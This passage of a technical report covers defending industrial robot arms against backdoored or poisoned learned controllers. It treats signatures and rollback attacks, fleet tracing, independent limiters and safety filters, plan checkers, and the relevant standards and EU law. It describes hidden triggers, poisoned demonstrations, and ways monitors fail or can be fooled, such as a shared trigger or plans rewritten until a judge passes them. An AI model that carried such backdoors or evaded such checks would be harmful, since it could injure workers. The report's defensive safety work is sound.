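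Three versions of the base model and four adapters make 12 possible combinations, each of which needs its own test report. If the robots accept any file with a valid signature, a site could run an untested combination even though both files are genuine. The engineer's signature at step 7 should therefore cover the whole combination.

A new base model needs a fresh search for hidden behaviour. It also needs a new adapter, because the correction BA was fitted to the old weights. The reviewed demonstrations remain usable, and their hashes prove that they have not changed.

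Attackers can also exploit old releases, because their signatures stay valid. Suppose version 3 had a backdoor and the integrator replaced it with version 4. An attacker who controls the update server could send out version 3 again, and a robot that checked only the signature would install it. The robot should keep a record of its latest version number and reject anything lower, unless a designated engineer signs an exception. The attacker could also block version 4 from arriving. Giving each approval an expiry date limits how long the robot can keep running version 3, but it also leaves arms idle whenever an ordinary network fault delays a renewal.

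### Finding every robot with a bad base model

The integrator learns that a base model it has used for a year contains a backdoor. It searches all 500 of its arms in service for that model's hash but finds no match, because every arm runs a merged and quantized file with its own hash.

The conversion records let the integrator trace a bad model to the robots that run it. The integrator uses the model's hash to look up the adapters it trained on that model, then the merged files, the releases and finally the robots. In a fleet of 500 arms, the search might go through four adapters and six releases to 340 arms. The other 160 use a different base model and can keep working. Without the records, the integrator would have to stop all 500 or guess which ones were affected.

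The integrator also needs to know what each robot is running now, which may differ from the last release the integrator sent. An arm that was switched off during an update could still have an older release. If each robot sends a signed report of its file hashes at start-up, the integrator can see which arms are out of date and which have not reported. A technician might also reinstall the bad model months later from a backup or a spare computer, so the integrator has to withdraw the model's approval as well as delete its files. The start-up check will then reject the model on any robot that has received the new list of approvals.

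The obvious replacement is the previous release, but it may come from the same base model, so the integrator has to check the records. If no clean release exists, the affected arms have to stop or handle only light boxes until the integrator builds one. The same search works for poisoned demonstrations, but deleting the recordings doesn't remove what the adapter learned from them, so the integrator has to train a new adapter without them.

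Provenance evidence covers only the ancestry that somebody recorded. Many models on public hubs are retrained copies of other models. If the publisher never mentioned that its base model came from an older one, and the older one turns out to have a backdoor, the integrator's search won't show that the two are related.

### Signatures over a robot's working life

An industrial robot may work for 15 years, and the cryptography behind its signatures must last that long or be replaceable. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so robot makers can't tell whether their signatures are affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and they report that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers,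 do not share the weaknesses. Both plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Anyone who could forge the integrator's signature could send the packing arm a tampered adapter, and the start-up check would accept it. An update can replace the signature scheme in ordinary software, but the key in the start-up chip may be permanent. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that hardware roots of trust and the signatures on firmware (a device's built-in software) may be difficult to update during a device's life, and that some equipment may need new hardware. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), written for industrial readers, lists the agency's recommended steps, which include replacing code signing and triaging systems that cannot be upgraded.

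Moving to a newer signature scheme doesn't guarantee security for 15 years either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in production is affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes separate results from Anthropic that weaken the mathematics behind two of the new US standards, including one for signatures, but don't break either in practice. A buyer should therefore ask whether the robot's maker can replace both the signature scheme and the start-up key on machines already in service. If the maker can't, the safety case needs a date by which the integrator will replace the hardware or stop relying on the signatures.

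### The evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence | Who must supply it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model is the file that the publisher released | Signature, checked with a key from outside the hub, and a log entry | Publisher | A thief may have the key, or the publisher may be hostile |
| The base model came from the declared data and program | Hardware-backed attestation of the training | Publisher and its computing provider | The declared data may be poisoned, and the attestation may not cover the graphics processors |
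| The demonstrations are the ones the vendor recorded | Hashes made at recording and signed on delivery | Vendor | The vendor or an employee may have staged bad recordings |
| The adapter came from the reviewed demonstrations and the approved base model | Training attestation and a second run by someone else | Integrator | Small differences between runs may hide a change |
| The installed model is a faithful conversion of the approved files | Conversion record, a repeat with the same hash, and tests of the final file | Integrator | The conversion program may be altered, or compression may bring out hidden behaviour |
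| The test results belong to the installed model | Signed report that contains the model's hash | Test team | The tests may not have included the trigger |
| Each robot runs an approved and current combination of files | Start-up check, version limit and signed reports from the robots | Robot maker and operator | Someone with physical access may alter the checking program, or the model in memory after start-up |
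| The operator can find and withdraw every copy of a bad model | Bills of materials, conversion records and fleet reports | Publisher, integrator and operator | Suppliers may omit a parent model, and robots that are offline may keep old files |

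## Containment that does not depend on trusting the model

Provenance evidence can show that the packing arm runs the approved file, but that file may still contain a hidden trigger. Containment aims to make such a trigger harmless by keeping the robot within safe limits even if the learned controller misbehaves. If it works, the arm is safe whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

### The argument and its premises

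The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the idea with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high protects people even if the walls are thin. The chapter treats machine-learned models as unreliable parts and recommends building safety mechanisms around them.

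For the packing arm, the argument runs:

- Premise: the integrator knows every way the arm can hurt someone.
- Premise: for each of these hazards, there is a limit on something measurable, such as speed, force or position, that prevents it.
- Premise: the limiter, the device that enforces these limits, is independent of the learned controller and out of a tamperer's reach.
- Premise: the arm has a safe state, and the limiter can always bring it there.
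- Conclusion: the arm is safe whatever the learned controller commands.

In Burton's notation, a model M is safe if A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i, so the claim depends on M. Suppose a limiter L turns any command u into a permitted one. The integrator then has to show that

for every input i and every command u, A(i) ⇒ G(i, L(i, u)).

M does not appear in this formula, so swapping a good model for a tampered one can't make the claim false.

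### Limits on speed, distance and force

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller slows or stops the arm when that distance gets too short. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, give the formula for the protective separation distance from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people:

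S = v_person × (t_react + t_brake) + v_arm × t_react + B + C + Z.

The person approaches at speed v_person during both the system's reaction time t_react and the arm's braking time t_brake. The arm keeps moving at speed v_arm during the reaction time, then travels a distance B while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before being detected, and Z is the total allowance for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, moved the distance formulas into a binding annex.

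Suppose the packing arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s, travelling 0.15 m as it brakes. C and Z together come to 0.2 m. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, which is the speed to assume beyond half a metre when nobody measures it, according to Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*. Then

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m.

None of these numbers depends on the model's weights, so the distance S is right whatever the model commands, provided something outside the model enforces the speed limit. Without that limit, a tampered model could drive the arm at 2 m/s. With the same brakes, the arm would take twice as long to stop and travel four times as far, and S would grow to 2.12 m. A scanner set to trigger at 1.09 m would then stop the arm too late.

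The arm can also slow down gradually. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows steadily from normal speed at the outer boundary to a stop at the inner one. Engineers can also solve the distance formula for speed. With a person 0.8 m away, the packing arm could safely move at up to about 0.65 m/s.

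Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but restricts how hard. Kim and colleagues use energy thresholds of 1.6 joules for the chest, 0.49 for the hand and 0.11 for the face. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so an arm that hits like a 5 kg object has to stay below 0.8 m/s near a chest and 0.44 m/s near a hand. Holding a 15 kg box lowers the limit near a hand to 0.22 m/s. The limiter can't rely on the learned controller to report the box's weight, so it needs its own load sensor or has to assume the heaviest box.

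Kim and colleagues calculated a peak energy of 0.295 joules from the movements their robot made in a factory. They left the face out of the assessment because its task keeps the robot below 1.2 m. This evidence is reasonable if the controller has not been tampered with, but a tampered controller could move the robot faster or higher. The integrator needs enforced limits on both speed and height to protect against tampering.

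### Overriding the learned controller

Fixed limits have to suit the worst case. The Simplex architecture is more flexible because it lets a complex, untrusted controller run the machine until a decision module detects danger and switches to a simple backup controller. The switch has to happen while the backup can still return the machine to a safe state. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, controlled a pendulum this way. They estimated the set of states from which the backup could rebalance the pendulum and used that set to decide when to switch.

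*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) applied the design to defend against malicious software. The motivation was Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from operators. It once ran a motor at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. In S3A, the backup controller and the decision module run on separate trusted hardware, so they can keep the plant safe even if an attacker controls the main computer.

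S3A also times the main program to detect intruders, and picks up changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. Timing probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a network's weights, because the tampered network performs the same arithmetic operations. The backup would still protect the machine, because it responds to physical danger whatever the cause.

Nesti and colleagues put both controllers on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts. The neural network runs on Linux in the untrusted part, while the safe part handles the sensors, the motors, the monitor and the backup. In tests on the pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented failures caused by the neural network. This design needs less hardware than one with two computers, but a flaw in the hypervisor could expose both parts.

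The backup controller may be hard to verify too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a similar approach, in which the system keeps computing safe trajectories and can return to the latest one at any time. A packing arm built this way would carry out a command only if it could still stop safely afterwards.

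A safety filter adjusts the controller's command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. Many filters use a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, and require

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle minus a margin of 0.1 m, and α is 2 per second. At 0.3 m from the obstacle, h is 0.2 m, so the arm may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. At 0.15 m, the limit is 0.1 m/s, and it reaches zero at the margin. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes a slack term that makes the constraint soft, so an integrator who wants a firm limit would have to remove the slack or add a separate stop.

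### Adelard's monitor architecture

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, offers three ways to justify using an AI component that may fail. Its failures may cause no hazard, other components may prevent the hazards, or the AI may reduce bigger risks than it creates. Containment uses the first two. The third is hard to apply to tampering because it requires an estimate of the risk that the AI adds, and an attacker has no failure rate on which to base one.

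The architecture has three kinds of monitor. The last column applies them to a packing controller with a backdoor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Packing arm example | Effect of a hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Inputs and surroundings are within the range the AI was designed for | Lighting and box size | An ordinary object may trigger the backdoor without raising an alarm |
| Health | The AI's internal state shows no sign of uncertainty or stress | The model's confidence in its next movement | The tampered model may report high confidence |
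| Behaviour | Outputs stay within limits known to be safe | Speed, position and gripper commands | An alarm, if the harmful action breaks a limit |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and notes that health monitors have many of the same assurance problems as the AI. Behaviour monitors are the most useful against tampering because they can work without information from the model.

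Adelard also distinguishes a safe region, where the system causes no hazard, from an effective region, where its developers know it works well. Normal operation should stay inside both, and the monitors intervene when the system leaves either. As with SACE's defined context, a hidden trigger can activate inside both regions, so engineers have to define the safe region by what the arm does as well as by the conditions around it.

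Once a monitor detects a problem, the system has to recover. Adelard expects an AI system to hand over to a person in many cases, because no conventional program can do the AI's job. Handing over to a person is too slow for the packing arm. A box released one metre above the floor lands in 0.45 seconds, so the protection has to be automatic.

Tighter limits are easier to monitor, but Adelard warns that they remove some of the benefits of using AI. It recommends further research on monitoring autonomous systems, whose possible actions are too varied to list in advance.

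### Hazards that speed and force limits miss

An independent interlock could stop the gripper from opening above somebody's feet, which the speed limiter can't do. The interlock would let the gripper open only when a position sensor shows that the arm is over the carton and a load sensor shows that something is supporting the box. The gripper should also need power to open, so it keeps its hold when the arm stops.

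A barrier can keep feet out from under the arm's path. It has to allow for sideways movement, since a box released at 1 m/s from a height of one metre lands about 0.45 m away. If the speed limit holds, a tampered controller can't throw the box much further.

With these protections, the integrator can address the heavy-box hazard by using established functional safety methods to show that the sensors and switches work. For this hazard, the integrator no longer has to prove that the base model, the adapter and the conversion are free of hidden behaviour.

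Tampering can still change how often the interlock has to work. Suppose the interlock fails once in 1,000 demands, and an untampered controller commands the gripper to open at the wrong moment about once a year. The interlock would fail to prevent a drop about once in a thousand years. A tampered controller could send that command for all 5,000 boxes it handles in a day, and about five would fall each day. The arm should therefore stop after the first blocked command and stay stopped until a person has investigated. An interlock rated for constant use would also help.

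A sharp tool is harder to contain because it can injure someone even at low speed. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 50 N/cm² over a square centimetre, but 5,000 N/cm² over a square millimetre. Kim and colleagues' energy calculation covers only blunt contact, even though one of their robot's two arms carries a soldering iron, which can burn someone without moving. Switching the iron off doesn't cool it immediately, so people need a guard or enough distance from it.

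Other harmful actions involve no dangerous movement. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that pours detergent into a glass and then empties the glass into a coffee maker. The robot could do this slowly and gently. A packing arm could similarly put a leaking bottle of cleaning fluid in a carton of food. The integrator could prevent this by keeping chemicals out of the arm's reach or by using a separate barcode reader that stops the line when two products shouldn't be packed together.

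Each of these protections was designed for a hazard that someone anticipated. The chapter *Safety* notes that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards. An attacker can search for a missing hazard that accidents may take years to expose.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

The packing arm has brakes and stays still when it loses power, but a walking robot falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. At Siemens, they built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety-rated controller that sends stop commands by radio.

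In the ordinary machine used for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power, and together they fail dangerously about 1.45 times in a billion hours. The humanoid has no equivalent and relies on its own balancing software to bring it to a standstill, but nobody has established how often that software fails. Stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall, and if the stop command arrives mid-step, the robot has to finish placing its foot first.

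Ding and colleagues cut communication with a G1 robot in four different ways, three times each. It came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22%, and they are not evidence about tampered balancing software. Laflamme took over the same model of robot from Bluetooth range.

The robot needs a lot of space even when its software works. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.76 m. The separation distance must also include the robot's movement and the sensor allowance. They don't claim certification for the whole system, and they recommend physical protection against falls caused by faulty balancing.

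### Limiters that a tamperer can reach

A limiter protects against tampering only if the tamperer can't alter it too. Kim and colleagues' safety monitor is a neural network that uses laser scans to predict which parts of the workspace are occupied. They describe it as an uncertified research prototype. If the packing arm's controller and monitor were both neural networks from one supplier, someone could plant a common-cause failure in which a single trigger makes the controller drop a box and the monitor miss the worker below.

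The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) is even less independent. It finds obstacles by reading the controller's attention, the internal numbers that show which parts of the image the model is using. A tampered model that ignores an obstacle could therefore cause the filter to miss it too. To check a monitor's independence, the integrator could switch off the learned controller's computer and see whether the monitor still gets everything it needs.

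Safety-rated hardware doesn't remove the need to trust the model if it acts on a value derived from the model's output. In Bricher and Müller's experimental system, neural networks locate people in camera images, and a separate program uses those locations to choose the robot's maximum speed. A safety controller then sends that speed to the robot as a safe signal. The controller may send the speed reliably, but the speed is wrong if the networks missed someone. One of the methods Bricher and Müller tested failed to detect people in some poses.

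If the 1.0 m/s limit is in a settings file on the same computer as the model, an intruder who replaces the adapter can also raise the limit. Mohan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only authorised engineers can reach the trusted hardware and that nobody updates it remotely. The packing arm's integrator can apply the same restrictions to the safety controller even if it updates the learned controller every month.

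Separate networks may not keep attackers away from critical controls. microkerneldude's *No Safety without (Cyber-)Security!* (2020) explains that cars keep critical controls on their own network, but some devices connect to several networks, and an attacker can use them to cross over. The Triconex intrusion showed that attackers also target safety systems directly. The packing arm's safety controller should therefore accept nothing from the learned controller except movement commands, and changing a limit should require a physical key at the cabinet.

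### How well checkers work

PROTEA checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. It shares some authors with *MuTRAP*, which built the tampered task planners. PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. A language model then checks each step in turn, using a record of earlier steps and their effects, and stops the plan if a step looks malicious. For example, pouring from a glass looks harmless unless the record shows that the glass contains detergent.

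To test it, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 household plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91 they wrote by hand. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Judge | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA: precision / recall |
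|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% / 94.0% | 80.7% / 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% / 85.5% | 75.4% / 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% / 95.5% | 68.9% / 94.6% |

For these three judges, checking step by step mostly added false alarms. They flagged steps such as walking towards a bin or switching on a second light. Three other models missed between 21% and 49% of malicious plans when they judged whole plans, and PROTEA substantially improved their recall. All six judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may do better.

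PROTEA depends on a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the room. An attacker with a copy of the judge could also rewrite a harmful plan until it passed. In a warehouse where nearly every plan is harmless, a much larger share of the alarms would be false than in this test. PROTEA can't detect a backdoor in the controller that carries out the plan. The instruction "Put the box in the carton" is safe, but a backdoored controller could still open the gripper too early.

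Safety filters work closer to the robot's movements. *VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that uses a barrier function to steer a robot arm around obstacles. With the model π0.5, AEGIS raised the share of simulated runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the model controlled only the arm's position, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it controlled the full range of movement. The arm still hit something in 22% to 31% of runs with the filter. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports better average results than AEGIS with a method that also guides the robot back to its task after a detour.

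Perception seems to be a major weakness of such filters. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that learned filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on two tasks when the filters had to find obstacles in images. The filters did better when given the obstacles' exact positions. Sensing is simpler for the packing arm's laser scanner, which only has to measure the distance to the nearest object, without recognising it.

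### What the limits cost

Kim and colleagues estimated how much safety stops slow production by recording the production of ten motors with workers nearby and replaying the data under different rules. Stopping whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table increased production time by 23%. Their neural monitor, which predicts which regions are occupied and often slows the robot instead of stopping it, increased production time by 9%. A version with zones that grow and shrink with the robot's speed increased it by 11%.

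If the same percentages applied to an arm that could otherwise pack 5,000 boxes a day, the simple rule would reduce its output to about 4,070 and the neural monitor to about 4,590. By choosing the simple rule, the integrator would give up roughly 520 boxes a day to avoid relying on a second neural network.

Bricher and Müller found a similar trade-off in a screw-tightening task. Their best neural method cut the robot's cycle time by more than 15% compared with a conventional laser scanner, and by up to 35% compared with running slowly all the time. They tested one person on one task, so the figures are only a rough guide.

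AEGIS's safety limits also improved task success, because a robot that knocks things over often fails its task. But a learned monitor used near people saves time by letting the robot move when a simple scanner would slow or stop it. An integrator could keep the scanner's limits and allow the learned monitor only to slow the arm further. Tampering with the monitor then couldn't make the arm more dangerous than the scanner allows, but the monitor wouldn't save any time.

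## What certification and law require

Probably nobody outside the integrator's firm has checked the packing arm's learned controller for tampering, and few of the rules would have required such a check. A buyer might assume otherwise, because the arm comes with certificates for some of its parts and a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European law.

### What a functional-safety certificate attests

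A functional-safety certificate attests that a particular product meets the requirements of a named standard, usually up to a stated SIL. IEC publishes IEC 61508 but leaves certification to independent bodies, according to the foreword to a draft of the new edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) gives the TÜVs, a group of testing and inspection companies, as an example. The TÜVs often assess components, such as the packing arm's safety controller, that manufacturers can reuse in many kinds of machine.

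A certificate for that controller is good evidence that the speed limiter's logic will work when needed. It doesn't cover the whole safety function, because the integrator still has to add a sensor, a power switch and the wiring between them. It also doesn't cover the learned controller, which is a separate product running on another computer.

A safety case concerns one system in one place, and it has to address anything that could make that system unsafe there, including things that no standard mentions. According to the IEC draft, a manufacturer may also use a safety case to show compliance with the standard, but a case written for that purpose only has to cover the standard's requirements.

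Some certification tests leave out security. According to the OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, the compliance tests for a safety specification exclude it on the assumption that the underlying communication mechanisms are secure enough. A product could therefore pass those tests with a serious security flaw.

### Malevolent acts in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508, the second, dates from 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in almost any industry. It requires engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse it, and if they identify specific threats, they should analyse vulnerabilities and specify security requirements.

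In a standard, "shall" is binding and "should" is a recommendation, so only the search for hazards is compulsory. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reviews the clauses and concludes that none requires any specific action to improve security. The part on hardware doesn't mention security. The part on software only calls for a component's safety manual to describe any security measures taken.

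The packing arm's integrator could follow the security clauses by writing "a supplier may tamper with the adapter" in its hazard analysis and commissioning a threat analysis, even if it did nothing further to protect the adapter.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) shows that voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. The new scope mentions AI and security, but the binding requirements on malevolent action cover only the hazard and risk analysis. For later stages, engineers have to turn to IEC 62443 and other documents.

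The 2025 draft went a little further in its wording, calling protective measures "essential" in every relevant phase once an assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk. But a few paragraphs later, it excluded the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging a safety system. An assessor could cite the first passage to insist on protection for the adapter, and the integrator could cite the exclusion in response.

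### Technical documents on AI and functional safety

Whether the new edition applies to a learned controller depends on a classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report covers three roles for AI: carrying out a safety function, controlling equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and helping engineers develop safety functions. The packing arm's controller has the second role.

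The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. The draft of IEC 61508 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with another specification, but not to Class III software. Under the draft, SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs Class III software. If a vision-language-action model is in Class III, which seems likely, a certificate could cover the computer inside the packing arm but not the model's weights.

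The report also grades how closely the AI is involved in safety. At level D, the AI has no effect on any safety function because engineers have separated the two, and existing standards suffice whatever the technology class. At level C, the AI has an indirect effect, for example by changing how often a safety system has to act.

The packing controller looks like level D on the design drawings, but a tampered controller could trigger the gripper interlock far more often. That fits the example for level C, and according to the report, there are no known methods sufficient for Class III technology at that level. If the arm locks itself after the first blocked command, the integrator has a better argument for level D.

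The report's discussion of attacks is mostly about altered inputs, such as stickers that fool a vision system. Only one short paragraph covers malicious training data, and it describes protecting data collection and learning as known issues. A technical report can't impose requirements, so an assessor can't fail the packing arm for not following the report.

The additional specification for Class II is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part document still in development. Part 2, the guidance, will include "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety", according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, the examples, is a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. General considerations would make engineers aware of poisoned demonstrations without specifying what evidence an assessor should ask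 for.

### Robot standards

ISO 10218 is the standard that most closely fits the packing arm. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot's integration into a complete application, including hazards from intended use and from misuse the integrator can reasonably foresee. ISO published the current edition in February 2025.

The 2025 edition also introduced cybersecurity requirements for the robot system, limited to threats that could affect the robot's safety. The requirements give no method for examining a trained network. An integrator could meet them by controlling who can connect to the arm, and still install a poisoned adapter through an approved connection.

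The technical specification IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), gives more detailed advice by identifying the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for a machine's safety-related control system. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, adopted it without changes as its own *Safety of machinery*. The specification covers weaknesses that an attacker can reach through other parts of the machine, so the packing arm's engineers would have to consider whether an intruder could get from the learned controller's computer to the safety controller. It does not cover a backdoor that makes the arm drop a box without tampering with the safety controller.

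Part 4-1 of IEC 62443, on secure product development, includes requirements for components a firm gets from outside. An assessor could reasonably treat a downloaded base model as such a component and ask how the integrator manages the risk. But the standard was written for conventional industrial software and gives no method for looking for a trigger in a model with seven billion weights.

These documents mostly don't cover walking robots. ISO 10218-2 excludes the mobility hazards of robots mounted on mobile platforms, and it also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including legged ones.

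Tampering would matter more under such a standard than it does for the packing arm. If a humanoid relies on a learned controller to come to a balanced stop, that controller helps perform a safety function, so its weights would have to meet the requirements for safety-related software. Those requirements need not apply to the packing arm's weights.

### The Machinery Regulation

EU law has a broader scope than the safety standards. The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive and will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation covers machines, related products and partly completed machinery sold or put into service in the EU. The integrator counts as the manufacturer of the finished packing installation.

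A section called "Protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not.

Whether an adapter is critical data depends on the rest of the safety case. The integrator can argue that the weights are not critical if an interlock prevents the gripper from dropping a heavy box, but they clearly are if nothing else protects the worker's feet. Good containment therefore reduces the legal duty to protect the weights, which is reasonable as long as the containment is independent of them.

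The regulation doesn't set out technical methods. EN 50742, a European standard, is meant to provide them. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* last reported on 5 October 2026 that the standard was still in its final vote. If it passes and the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a machine whose manufacturer follows it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

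### The draft of EN 50742

CENELEC's public draft *Safety of machinery* (2026) defines corruption as accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data that could result in a hazardous situation. This definition covers an intruder who replaces the adapter on an installed arm, but probably not a vendor who poisons demonstrations, because the integrator later trains on them and installs the result legitimately.

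Designers start with an ordinary risk assessment, then assess threats. They should eliminate each dangerous vulnerability if they can, reduce it if they can't, and use the user's instructions to explain what remains. Under the draft, they consider how easily an attack could succeed but ignore the likelihood of becoming a target, because nobody can predict it.

Each safety function then gets a safety-related security level, or SRSL. This is how two of the requirements grow stricter:

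| Level | Typical situation | Integrity of software and critical information | Authenticity of safety software at installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | Completely isolated safety system | No requirement | No requirement |
| SRSL1 | Attack possible only in very specific circumstances | Check at start-up, for example with a checksum | No requirement |
| SRSL2 | Attack reasonably likely | Check at start-up and periodically | Check, for example with a signature |
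| SRSL3 | Attack highly likely, for example over the internet | Cryptographic check at start-up and periodically | Check with a signature or equivalent |

The packing arm's safety controller receives movement commands from the learned controller, so it isn't completely isolated and needs at least SRSL1. If the learned controller's computer downloads files from the internet, an assessor could argue for SRSL3. At SRSL1, an ordinary checksum at start-up is enough, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who can also replace the reference value.

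The larger limitation is that the levels apply to safety functions, and the learned controller performs none. The draft defines critical data as data whose manipulation can increase a hazard, which includes the packing weights if the arm has no interlock. But it applies the protection requirements only to safety functions and their interfaces.

The logging rules have the same gap. For at least five years, the machine must keep records of changes to safety settings and safety software, and of some changes to operator displays. The draft adds that other interventions need no record. An integrator following the draft could therefore install a new adapter on the arm without logging it, although the regulation itself refers more broadly to modification of the installed software. The final text may close this gap, but until it does, a careful integrator should log every adapter change.

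The draft also excludes external systems, though it covers the machine's interfaces to them. The model hub, the vendor's recording studio and the integrator's training computer would therefore be out of scope.

One of its premises, that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards", is doubtful for learned controllers. It holds only if the hazard analysis lists everything the arm can physically do, including swinging a box over the walkway.

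### The AI Act's robustness duties

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly addresses this report's subject. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks on training data ("data poisoning") and on pretrained components ("model poisoning"). A hostile demonstration vendor would carry out the first kind of attack, and a hostile base-model publisher would carry out the second.

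However, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union law meant to simplify the rules, removed machinery from the part of the act that imposes these duties directly. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the act's requirements on robustness, security, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

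Until then, a manufacturer can use the technical standards written for the AI Act to support a presumption that its AI meets the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that where no suitable standard exists, manufacturers still have to assess risks using current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

Trade unions object to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that it leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties, and that standards can't create a protection missing from the law. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. An investigator looking for a backdoor would have the same problem.

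Their concern about what the replacement rules will contain is fair, because nobody has seen the final requirements. The delay is a weaker objection, because the same law postponed the AI Act's own duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, and machinery would have had to wait until then anyway. According to EUROGIP, the official aim is to reorganise the duties without abandoning them, but the result will depend on the Commission's text.

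None of this is likely to help with the packing arm's adapter. The duties apply only to AI that is a safety component or is itself a regulated machine, and only where the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for machine learning with self-evolving behaviour that ensures a safety function, but the packing controller only packs and ensures no safety function. Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing "safety component" further could exclude even AI-supported braking.

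### The Cyber Resilience Act

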